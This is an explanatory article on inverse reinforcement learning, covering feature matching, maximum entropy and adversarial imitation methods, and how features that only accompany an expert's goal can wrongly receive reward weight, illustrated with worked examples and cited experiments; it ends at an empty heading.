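# Learning reward functions from demonstrations when unvalued features are mistaken for goals

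## Rewards, features and learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses recordings of an expert, human or machine, performing an activity to infer a reward function, which is a rule that scores states of the world or actions by how much the expert wants them. Each recording is a demonstration, a sequence of the states the expert passed through and the actions the expert took. Roboticists use IRL when a task is easier to show than to specify. Economists separately arrived at much the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures together.

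Any demonstration has many properties, and the expert cares about only some of them. Suppose a robot records a person carrying a mug of coffee across a table. The mug travels in an arc that passes wide of a laptop and close to a colleague. The person may have wanted to keep the coffee away from the laptop, to stay near the colleague, or both, or they may simply tend to move in curves. The recording alone doesn't show which explanation is right. This example follows one that *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses to motivate adding verbal instructions to demonstrations.

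Physically correcting the robot leaves the same ambiguity. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. A learner can fit the correction with any of these features and still have the wrong one.

### The decision problem

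IRL takes its formal setting from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the version that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt, it has six parts:

- a set of states S, each a description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions A;
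- transition probabilities T, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1;
- a distribution D from which the starting state comes;
- a reward function R.

In the robot version of the mug task, Hwang and colleagues describe a state with 19 numbers that record the position and rotation of the robot's gripper and of the table, laptop and human around it. An action would be a small movement of the arm. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state description has to include anything from the past that still matters. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

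A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, and the value of the policy is the discounted reward it collects on average:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)]

Here E is the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, and the sum runs over the time steps t. Reinforcement learning starts from R and searches for a policy of high value. IRL starts from demonstrations of a policy, usually along with the other five parts of the MDP, and infers the missing R. This requires an assumption about how the expert's behaviour relates to what the expert wants. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying to maximise the unknown reward, though not necessarily succeeding.

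### Features and feature expectations

A reward function could assign an unrelated number to every state, but then nothing learned about one state would apply to another. The usual remedy is to describe states by features, measured properties such as "in the right lane" or "distance to the laptop", and to score a state by a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w_1 φ_1(s) + w_2 φ_2(s) + … + w_k φ_k(s)

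The vector φ(s) lists the k feature measurements in state s, and w lists the reward weights, one per feature. Abbeel and Ng scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Their driving simulator has 15 features. Five describe the car's position across the road, including off the road on either side, and ten describe the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

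Linearity is less restrictive than it seems, because the designer can choose the features freely. With a separate feature for every pair of state and action, the weighted sum can represent any reward, but it loses the generalisation that features were meant to provide. Even a few features allow many possible experts. Hwang and colleagues simulate people who care about up to five properties of the robot's motion (distance from the table, the laptop, the human and the human's face, and the tilt of the mug). A person may favour, dislike or ignore each property, which gives 242 distinct preferences, not counting indifference to everything.

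With a linear reward, the value of a policy takes a simple form. The weights are constants, so they come out of the sum and out of the average:

E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature. It depends on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward weights. Together with those weights, it determines the policy's value.

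In a small example, the person carries the mug along the arc in three steps and sets it down beside the colleague. Three features each equal 1 when true and 0 otherwise: the mug is near the laptop, the mug is near the colleague, and the mug is off the straight line between start and finish. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Step t | Discount γ^t | Near laptop | Near colleague | Off the straight line |
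|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted total | | 0 | 1.71 | 0.9 |

If the person always moves this way, the bottom row is μ(π) = (0, 1.71, 0.9). If the person's route varies, μ(π) is the average of the routes' totals. If the straight route passes the laptop at step 1 and ends beside the colleague, as the arc does, its totals are (0.9, 0.81, 0). Ten recordings, eight along the arc and two straight, then give an estimate of (0.18, 1.53, 0.72). Abbeel and Ng estimate an expert's feature expectations this way, by averaging the discounted totals over the recorded trajectories.

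The arc is worth 0.9 more than the straight route under each of three candidate sets of weights. If the person only dislikes being near the laptop, w = (−1, 0, 0), the arc is worth 0 and the straight route −0.9. If the person only likes being near the colleague, w = (0, 1, 0), the arc is worth 1.71 and the straight route 0.81. If the person only likes leaving the straight line, w = (0, 0, 1), the arc is worth 0.9 and the straight route 0. A learner given only the person's preference for the arc over the straight route therefore can't use these values to choose among the three sets.

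### Learning a reward instead of copying actions

Behavioural cloning may avoid this problem because it does not try to infer what the expert wants. It fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and never uses a reward function. (Some writers use "imitation learning" only for cloning, while others use it for both cloning and IRL.) Its best-known weakness, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as covariate shift, is that small errors carry the cloned policy into states the expert rarely or never visited, where it has few examples to go by and makes larger errors.

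IRL first infers a reward from the demonstrations, and a planning or reinforcement learning algorithm then computes a policy for that reward. This extra stage is useful because a reward should still apply where the recorded actions do not. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which does not help at an intersection the expert never reached. A reward that favours higher speed limits and fewer stop signs applies there as well. Using a learned reward to train a policy in an environment other than the one demonstrated is called transfer. The textbook adds that the best policy for the expert may be a poor one for a robot with a different body or capabilities, so even copying the expert's actions perfectly could be a mistake.

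Abbeel and Ng trace the idea to the presupposition in reinforcement learning that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They also had a practical motive. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, because they would have to quantify every trade-off between following distance, speed, lane changes and other factors.

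Economists estimate preferences for a similar reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the tax, so the economists could not simply extrapolate from past records to the effect of a lower tax. Instead, they estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and computed how the same buyers would behave under other taxes. Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, which according to Rawat and Rust is the largest published use of IRL in a real-world setting.

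All this depends on inferring the right preferences. Rawat and Rust note that cloning does not assume that the recorded actions were optimal. IRL, however, infers preferences by assuming that people act on them. The difference matters for habits, such as an expert's habit of moving in curves. A cloned policy may well reproduce the habit, but roughly as often as the expert did and in similar places. If IRL gives the habit a positive reward weight, an algorithm that maximises the reward can earn more by producing the habit more than the expert ever did, including in places where it does harm.

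### Valued and confounded features

A feature is *valued* if its weight in the expert's true reward is not zero. The weight may be negative, so "near the laptop" is a valued feature for a person protecting a laptop, even though the person dislikes it. A feature is *confounded* if it correlates with the expert's valued behaviour in the data but has no weight in the true reward. If the person with the mug cares only about the laptop, then nearness to the colleague and departure from the straight line are both confounded.

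Whether a feature is confounded therefore depends on both the feature and the set of recordings. If the colleague's chair is moved to the other side of the table for half the recordings, nearness to the colleague no longer correlates with avoiding the laptop, even though the person's wishes have not changed.

Some confounded features are accidents of the scene, like the position of that chair, and some are habits. Others are by-products of getting what one wants, and these can make up a large part of the behaviour. In one of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations, a simulated car moved faster than all the other traffic and could not slow down. The driver followed a style called "right lane nice", keeping to the right lane but leaving the road to avoid hitting cars. Over two minutes of driving, the measured feature expectations were 0.71 for the right lane and 0.29 for off the road on the right, on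 a scale where the five road positions add up to 1. Nobody wrote down the driver's true reward, but according to the description of the style, leaving the road was a means of avoiding collisions. To a learner with only the totals, it would be the second most prominent thing the driver did. According to Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a method that aims to match such totals will reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of a demonstration.

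*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction for rewards learned from judgements about which of two trajectories is better. It separates causal features, which influence the true reward, from nuisance variables, which do not but may correlate with the causal features through a shared cause or bias in how the data were generated. In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the trajectories approach the mouth from the front, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth falls as the distance between them falls. The learned reward often relied on the signed difference, which gives a spoon behind the patient's head a better score than one at the mouth. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) describes a comparable problem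 for demonstrations, in which a learned reward absorbs spurious correlations and an agent that optimises it may fail to learn anything meaningful.

The spoon behind the head is an example of a *wrong-proxy policy*, one that pursues a confounded feature at the expense of valued ones. A learned reward can give weight to a confounded feature without producing such a policy. Suppose the learner settles on w = (0, 1, 0) for the mug, so that only nearness to the colleague counts, while the person cares only about the laptop. On the original table, the learned and true rewards both favour the arc, and the robot behaves well. But if the laptop is on the route close to the colleague, that route brings the mug near both at step 1, while a detour avoids both. The two routes are otherwise alike in the features that either reward counts. The close route scores 0.9 higher than the detour under the learned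 reward and 0.9 lower under the true one, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop.

No one could have predicted this from the original recordings. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions are consistent with the same observed behaviour. Some differ only in ways that never change the best policy, such as scale, and one can ignore those differences. Others lead to different policies, but perhaps only in states that no demonstration contains. The problem for IRL is to determine whether an expert's behaviour shows which features the expert wants or only which features happened to be there.

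## How feature matching works and what it guarantees

Feature matching lets a learner perform as well as an expert without working out which features the expert values. A policy with the same feature expectations as the expert's earns the same reward under any weighting of the features, including the expert's own. A robot that matches all the feature totals of the person with the mug will do as well by that person's standards, whether the person cared about the laptop, the colleague or the curve. The method computes reward weights, but only to find the matching policy.

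### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner has demonstrations, a list of features, a model of the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find the best policy for any given reward. Their algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, from the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations.
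3. Find the weights w, forming a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
4. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, go to step 6.
5. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for the reward w·φ, add it to the collection, and return to step 3.
6. Find the weighted average of the collected policies' feature expectations that lies closest to μ_E, and use the weights of that average as probabilities. At the start of each run, the learner draws one policy with these probabilities and follows it to the end.

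Step 3 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, a guess at a reward that would explain why the expert behaves unlike any policy in the collection. In geometric terms, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations, and w points towards the expert from the nearest mixture of the policies found so far. A simpler version of the algorithm makes this explicit. It keeps a running mixture with feature expectations μ̄ and sets

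w = μ_E − μ̄

so a feature gets a positive weight when the expert shows more of it than the mixture does, and a negative weight when the expert shows less.

The mug example needs only two rounds if the arc and the straight route are the only routes. Eight of the ten recordings follow the arc, so the expert's totals for the laptop, the colleague and the curve are (0.18, 1.53, 0.72). If the first policy always goes straight, its totals are (0.9, 0.81, 0), and subtracting them from the expert's gives (−0.72, 0.72, 0.72). The learner therefore penalises the laptop and rewards the colleague and the curve, all by the same amount. The best policy for that reward always takes the arc, with totals (0, 1.71, 0.9). A mixture that takes the arc four times in five matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops without having had to test which of the three features the person cared about.

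### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the final policy π has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's. For any weights w that form a vector of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1·ε = ε

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Since w·μ(π) is the value of the policy and w·μ_E is the value of the expert's behaviour, the two values differ by at most ε. This holds for every permitted w, so it holds for the expert's true weights even though they are unknown.

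The list of features may include any number that the expert does not value, because a feature's true weight can be zero. Leaving out a valued feature is worse. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features plus some remainder, the learner's shortfall can grow in proportion to the largest value of the remainder. The bound also limits how much the learner can outperform the expert, so a policy that matches a clumsy expert performs about as badly.

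The derivation does not compare the learned weights with the true ones. Abbeel and Ng write that their guarantees depend on matching feature expectations, "not on recovering the true underlying reward function". The algorithm doesn't return a single reward. Each round produces its own weights and a policy that is optimal for them, and the final mixture may combine policies from many rounds. The guarantee applies to that mixture in the environment of the demonstrations, but not to a new policy trained on one round's weights, whether in the same environment or another.

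*Principles of Robot Autonomy* still presents feature matching as a way to avoid having to recover the true weights. Inferring the expert's motives from her feature counts requires a further assumption, that she visits features often because she values them. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this assumption when it describes the counts as defining which features the expert often visits, "and thus, implicitly revealing her preferences". The proof above does not depend on it, and holds even when the expert visits a feature often out of habit or as a by-product of pursuing something else.

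The learner must also estimate μ_E from a limited number of recordings. With k features, m demonstrations are enough to achieve the bound with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

For 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, an ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible total and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this comes to about 100,000 demonstrations. In practice, far fewer can be enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 regions, about one in ten of which carried a reward. It approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more. When the learner knew in advance which regions carried rewards, it needed fewer still. Unvalued features can therefore increase the number of demonstrations needed even when they don't make the final policy worse.

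### The weights in the driving experiment

The same paper includes a table of weights that the algorithm found in the driving simulator. One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers picked one of the resulting policies by inspection. Two of the styles are especially useful here because their descriptions make the driver's goal clear. The "nasty" driver was to hit as many cars as possible, and the "middle lane" driver was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars.

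| Style | | Collision | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty | Driver | 0.1167 | 0 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0 |
| | Learned policy | 0.1332 | 0 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0 |
| | Weight | +0.2340 | −0.1098 | +0.0092 | +0.0487 | +0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Middle lane | Driver | 0.0600 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0542 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
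| | Weight | +0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | +0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The middle-lane driver was in collision 6 per cent of the time, and collisions received a weight of +0.0094. The simulated car can only choose a lane or leave the road, so a driver who never leaves the middle lane cannot affect how many cars are in the way. The collisions were only a by-product of staying in that lane. Their positive weight did no harm here, and the learned policy stayed in the middle lane throughout. Under the learned reward, leaving that lane lowers the reward by at least 0.82 per time step, nearly 90 times the amount a collision adds.

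For the nasty driver, the largest weight in the table is on collisions, as it should be, but the middle and right lanes also have positive weights, +0.0487 and +0.0576. The car is always in exactly one of five positions across the road, so adding the same number to all five position weights would change no decision, and only the differences between them matter. The learned reward is 0.048 higher per time step in the right lane than in the left, about a fifth of the reward for a collision. A driver who only wants to hit cars has a reason to stay on the road, where the cars are, but no reason to prefer one lane to another unless it has more traffic.

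The position weights in all five rows of the full table add up to zero, apart from rounding, as the geometry of step 3 predicts. The weights are proportional to the expert's totals minus those of a mixture of policies, and the shares of time in the five positions add up to 1 for both the expert and the mixture. A positive weight on collisions for the middle-lane driver therefore means that this driver collided more often than the mixture did, and the weight would be the same even if the driver had hated every collision.

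Abbeel and Ng write that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found", but add that the values generally make intuitive sense. Most of the entries do. For example, the weight on collisions was negative for the driver whose first priority was to avoid them.

The table is only one example of unvalued features receiving weight in a system that worked. It doesn't show how often this happens or how large such weights tend to be. It rests on a single short recording per style and on policies that the researchers chose by eye, and there was no true reward to compare the weights with. It lists 6 of the 15 features and omits the nine other distances to the nearest car, so a reader cannot tell whether the learned reward ranked a collision above or below a near miss. Two of the recordings, "right lane nice" and "right lane nasty", also have the same two lane frequencies, 0.7058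 and 0.2908, in opposite columns, which is odd for separate drives.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Many different policies can match the same expert, and the algorithm above has no rule for choosing among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) considers all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature expectations and chooses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), where τ is a trajectory. Entropy is highest when probability is spread evenly, so this choice adds no preference among trajectories beyond what the matching requires. If the only three routes between two places have identical features, each gets a probability of one third.

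The form of the solution follows from a standard calculation. To maximise entropy under the matching constraint, one attaches a multiplier to each feature, collects the multipliers in a vector w, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero. The result is

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Here φ(τ) is the vector of feature totals along the trajectory, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(τ)) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add to 1. The multipliers w serve as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

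The learner finds w by making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is w·φ(τ) − log Z(w), and the derivative of log Z(w) is the average of φ(τ) under the learner's own distribution. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

gradient = μ_E − Σ P(τ) φ(τ)

or the expert's features minus the learner's features. If the expert shows more of a feature than the learner currently does, its weight rises, and if the expert shows less, its weight falls. When the gradient reaches zero the features match, and, as Ziebart and colleagues point out, the learner performs as well as the demonstrations whatever weights the expert actually had.

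The matching distribution of highest entropy is unique. If two different distributions both matched the expert and tied for the highest entropy, their average would also match, and it would have higher entropy than either, because mixing two different distributions evenly always gives more entropy than the average of the two. No similar argument applies to the weights. In the mug example, the learner has to make the arc four times as probable as the straight route, so the arc must be worth log 4, or about 1.39, more. The two routes differ by (−0.9, 0.9, 0.9) in their features, which leaves one equation for three weights:

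−w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.54

Each of the three single-feature rewards satisfies the matching constraint once multiplied by 1.54. A learner that starts from zero and follows the gradient moves all three weights by equal amounts and ends at about (−0.51, 0.51, 0.51). All four sets of weights give the same distribution over the two routes. Gleave and Toyer derive the weights as penalties that enforce the matching constraint and write that one is "(somewhat) justified" in interpreting them as a reward function.

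The exponential formula suits environments where each action has only one possible result. When results depend on chance, it can treat good luck as something the expert can choose. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a choice between a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a heavy loss, and a longer route that always succeeds. The formula can predict that an expert would take the shortcut even though it is worse on average. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, avoids this error by counting only the randomness in the expert's own choices. Its gradient is still the expert's features minus the learner's. According to Rawat and Rust, the method is nearly equivalent to economists' dynamic discrete choice models.

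Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the most probable route under the model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that always predicted the fastest route reached 72.4 per cent, and the best competing IRL method 77.7 per cent. Because this test measures prediction, a road feature that merely correlates with what drivers want would help the model as much as one they care about, provided the correlation also holds on the held-back trips.

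### Adversarial imitation as matching with learned features

Both methods need someone to write a list of features. Adversarial imitation removes the list by treating feature matching as a game. For a given policy π, the weights of length at most 1 that best separate the expert from the learner point along μ_E − μ(π), and the gap under those weights is ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖. Features can then be matched by having one player choose weights to widen the gap while the other changes the policy to close it.

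*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the weighted sum in this game with a neural network, called a discriminator, that takes a state and an action and estimates whether they came from the expert or the learner. In each round, the learner runs its current policy, the discriminator trains on the new data and the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning step changes the policy so that the discriminator is more likely to classify its behaviour as the expert's. The discriminator learns its own features during training, and these can include any regularity that distinguishes the expert from the learner.

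If the discriminator could be any function and the data were unlimited, the learner would have to match how often the expert takes each action in each state. Ho and Ermon prove a result of this kind, but they note that a learner that exactly matched a few recordings could never enter a state missing from them. Their method penalises differences more gently. On the harder of their nine simulated control tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. Matching a fixed list of features worked well on three simple tasks, but on a simulated walking robot called Ant it did consistently worse than random actions.

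A similar guarantee holds for these methods. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) brings them into one framework and bounds how far a learner can fall short of the expert. If the average gap between learner and expert is at most ε per time step on every function available to the discriminator, and the true reward is one of those functions, then over T steps the learner loses at most an amount proportional to εT. For methods that train only on the states in the expert's recordings, the loss can grow with T² instead. Like Abbeel and Ng's bound, this one applies to performance under the true reward even if nobody identifies that reward.

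Reading a reward from the discriminator is harder than reading it from a list of weights. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator gives a probability of one half everywhere, so the signal that trained the policy no longer favours any action. Before that point, the discriminator estimates how much more or less often the expert visits each state and takes each action than the current learner does. These frequencies depend on how the environment responds to actions, and Rawat and Rust warn that a policy trained on such a signal fails when the environment changes. A variant called adversarial IRL gives the discriminator a structure intended to separate the reward from the effects of the environment.

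Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, argue that the discriminator is prone to learning spurious correlations in the expert's data. It is trained to use any feature that helps tell the expert's behavior from the learner's, and an incidental feature may be easier to use than a relevant one. They compare the learner to a camera operator who gets feedback from a program that distinguishes cows from camels. If the program relies on the background, the operator may film scenery with no animal in it.

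Researchers who apply adversarial imitation to language models have met the same problem. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a model learns to reason by producing answers that a critic cannot tell from an expert's. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that if all expert texts count as good and all model texts as bad, the discriminator learns to recognise style instead of sound reasoning. To make style a less reliable cue, they also count a model's text as good when its final answer agrees with the expert's, and they add expert texts with deliberate errors to the bad examples. With the best setting for each case, their method beat supervised training on the expert texts in seven of nine combinations of model and task.

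*Right in the Right Way* (2026) returns to having a person decide in advance which properties of the learner's behaviour can be compared, as in Abbeel and Ng's simulator. Its discriminator trains only on model answers that have already passed a correctness check, and it receives the output of a task-specific feature extractor instead of the raw text.

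## How an unvalued feature acquires reward weight

Feature matching doesn't account for the expert's reasons, so a feature that merely accompanies the goal can receive as much weight as the goal itself. A simple example with two routes shows how this leads from the demonstrations to a bad choice.

### The delivery example

A courier chooses between two routes. Route A reaches the goal and crosses one blue tile, while route B misses the goal and crosses no blue tiles. The learner describes a route by two features, whether it reaches the goal and how many blue tiles it crosses, so A has features (1, 1) and B has (0, 0). The courier cares only about the goal but makes mistakes, and so takes A on only 90 per cent of trips. Rewards are not discounted, which keeps the arithmetic short.

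Route A has reward w_1 + w_2 and route B has reward 0, so the maximum entropy formula gives

P(A) = exp(w_1 + w_2) / (exp(w_1 + w_2) + 1)

This equals 0.9 when exp(w_1 + w_2) = 9, so w_1 + w_2 = ln 9 ≈ 2.197. The learner can infer only this sum from the demonstrations. The true reward (2.197, 0) predicts the courier's behaviour perfectly, but so does (0, 2.197), under which the courier cares only about blue tiles. This is why Ziebart and colleagues call recovering exact reward weights an "ill-posed problem".

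A learner still has to return one pair of weights. If it starts from (0, 0), it takes each route half the time and averages 0.5 on both features, while the courier averages 0.9 on both. The gradient is therefore (0.4, 0.4), which raises both weights equally. Because the two features are equal on every recorded route, the weights stay equal at every later step and settle at about 1.099 each. This is also the smallest-norm solution, the point on the line w_1 + w_2 = 2.197 closest to zero. A learner with a slight penalty on squared weights reaches nearly the same weights.

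Now suppose two new routes open. One reaches the goal without crossing any blue tiles, (1, 0), and the other crosses three blue tiles and misses the goal, (0, 3). The table gives each new route's reward and the choices the maximum entropy formula predicts. The last row is for a learner whose feature list omits the goal.

| Reward | Weights (goal, blue) | Chooses A over B | Reward of (1, 0) | Reward of (0, 3) | Chooses (1, 0) over (0, 3) |
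|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2.197, 0) | 90% | 2.197 | 0 | 90% |
| Learned from both features | (1.099, 1.099) | 90% | 1.099 | 3.296 | 10% |
| Learned without "goal" | (none, 2.197) | 90% | 0 | 6.592 | 0.1% |

All three rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. On the new routes, however, the reward learned from both features reverses the courier's preference, and a planner that always maximises it would never deliver the parcel. This can happen even when blue has less weight than the goal. The blue route scores higher whenever 3w_2 is greater than w_1, which means blue has more than a quarter of the total weight. With ten blue tiles on the route, the threshold would be one eleventh.

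When "goal" is missing from the list, blue is the only feature that can explain why the courier prefers A, so the learner assigns the whole 2.197 to blue. Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias when it occurs in regression. The learner's predictions for A and B are as accurate as before, so they don't reveal the error.

In either case, more trips would make the estimate of the sum more precise, with a standard error of about 0.33 after 100 trips and 0.033 after 10,000. But they would not help divide the sum between the two features, however many there were, because every trip along A adds one to both.

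Even the equal division depends on the units. If the learner records blue floor in square feet, with four to a tile, route A has features (1, 4). The smallest-norm weights are then about 0.129 for the goal and 0.517 per square foot of blue, which makes one tile worth 2.068, or 94 per cent of the total. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a proof that the accuracy of IRL is closely tied to the scaling of the correct features. It also concludes that a good feature list must cover the different things the expert wants and distinguish between them.

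Much of the experimental evidence on confounding comes from rewards learned from comparisons of two trajectories. The usual model, Bradley-Terry, gives the probability of preferring A to B as exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is a trajectory's total reward. For two routes this is the formula above, so comparisons leave the same weights undetermined. But comparisons usually include bad trajectories that an expert would rarely demonstrate, so they give the learner more information. A confounded feature that still has reward weight after many comparisons would therefore probably also get weight from demonstrations.

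The delivery example does not explain why the goal and the blue tile occur together. The reason determines which further demonstrations, if any, would separate them.

### By-products of the valued act

Sometimes the valued act causes the unvalued feature. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives a simple grid-world example. An agent carrying a glass of water has to walk to a goal cell. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop, calm water predicts success, although stopping anywhere would calm the water.

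In a version with a row of lava to cross, agents trained with standard preference learning had an average return of 8.70 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.83. The spread is large because the agents learned the goal in some runs but not in others. Chen and colleagues found that the methods they compared differed mainly in how often a run settled on the spurious feature.

By-products can mislead a learner even when its training labels are perfect. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained neural networks to predict the true reward in Atari games from an expert's play. They then blurred parts of the screen to find which ones affected the prediction. In Seaquest, the most important region was the score display, which changes as a result of the reward. In Breakout, it was the ball. The score display there updates one time step after the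 reward, too late to help predict it. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest predictions became much noisier, but the Breakout predictions did not change.

Michaud and colleagues also found a less obvious by-product in a grid world where the agent earns a reward for standing on a goal block. The agent hides the block when it reaches it, and the learned reward depended on whether a block was visible. They confirmed this with artificial images. The reward was close to 1 when they deleted the block, even with the agent nowhere near a goal, and close to 0 when they added another block, even with the agent standing on one. They also describe a driving reward that depends on the brake indicator, which lights up because the driver brakes.

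Length may be a by-product of this kind when a reward model scores a language model's answers during training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists response length and stylistic bias among the factors that can affect a learned reward without influencing the true one. A thorough answer tends to be longer than a careless one, so if raters choose thorough answers, the reward model's training data will tend to favor long ones too. Some raters may also like long answers, in which case length is a valued feature for them.

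More demonstrations of the same kind do not help if the act always produces the by-product and nothing else in the recordings does. Another thousand expert games of Seaquest would still show the score changing with each reward. The learner needs to see the by-product without the act, such as an agent standing still away from the goal with calm water in its glass. Experts seldom provide such recordings because they show failure. Chen and colleagues added randomly appearing obstacles to one version of their task, partly because obstacles can stop the agent in cells other than the goal, but the standard method still did poorly in some runs.

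### Constraints of the environment

Two features can also coincide because of how someone arranged the scene, with neither causing the other. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm two cubes and labelled the trajectory that handled the larger one as better. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training and the smaller one always blue. They then swapped the colours and tested whether the learned reward still favoured the larger cube.

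A reward learned from camera images ranked 83.3 per cent of new pairs correctly with the original colours and 16.7 per cent with the colours swapped. Guessing would get half of them right, so the reward was mostly following colour. When the model received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers, swapping the colours reduced its accuracy from 98.0 to 54.0 per cent, close to guessing. Neither model's accuracy with the original colours showed how far it would fall.

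Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues also trained one model on picking and placing together and increased the number of comparisons of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 per task. With the colours swapped, accuracy rose from 57.3 to 69.3 per cent on picking and from 66.7 to 76.7 per cent on placing, though placing accuracy had been higher with half as much data. The researchers argue that extra samples reinforce the model's reliance on colour. The small gain might come from mixing the tasks, because the larger cube was blue in the placing task, so colour and size did not coincide perfectly across the dataset.

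If the constraint has exceptions, more data should help. In another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to pick up a key, which is yellow with 90 per cent probability in training. A thousand recordings would therefore contain about a hundred exceptions. A learner could use these to separate colour from object type, although it may still do well on most of its training data without using them.

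Rebalancing the demonstrations can help more than adding new ones. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that learned to take a book from a shelf by pulling it either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour. The paper's method found that the demonstrations causing failures were horizontal pulls against a white background. Filtering the dataset to restore the balance gave a success rate of 84 per cent. This robot learned a policy without a reward, but the data would be just as unbalanced if used for IRL.

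Correcting a robot's movement cannot separate two features that are linked by the layout of the scene. Ngui and colleagues placed a cup beside a laptop and taught a simulated arm to avoid the laptop by moving the arm away from it. The cup was irrelevant, but each correction also moved the arm away from the cup. All of the models they tested learned to avoid the area around both objects, regardless of the number of corrections. When the researchers instead kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop, one of the models learned something close to the intended feature, because the objects were no longer together and the model could distinguish their effects.

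### Habits of the expert

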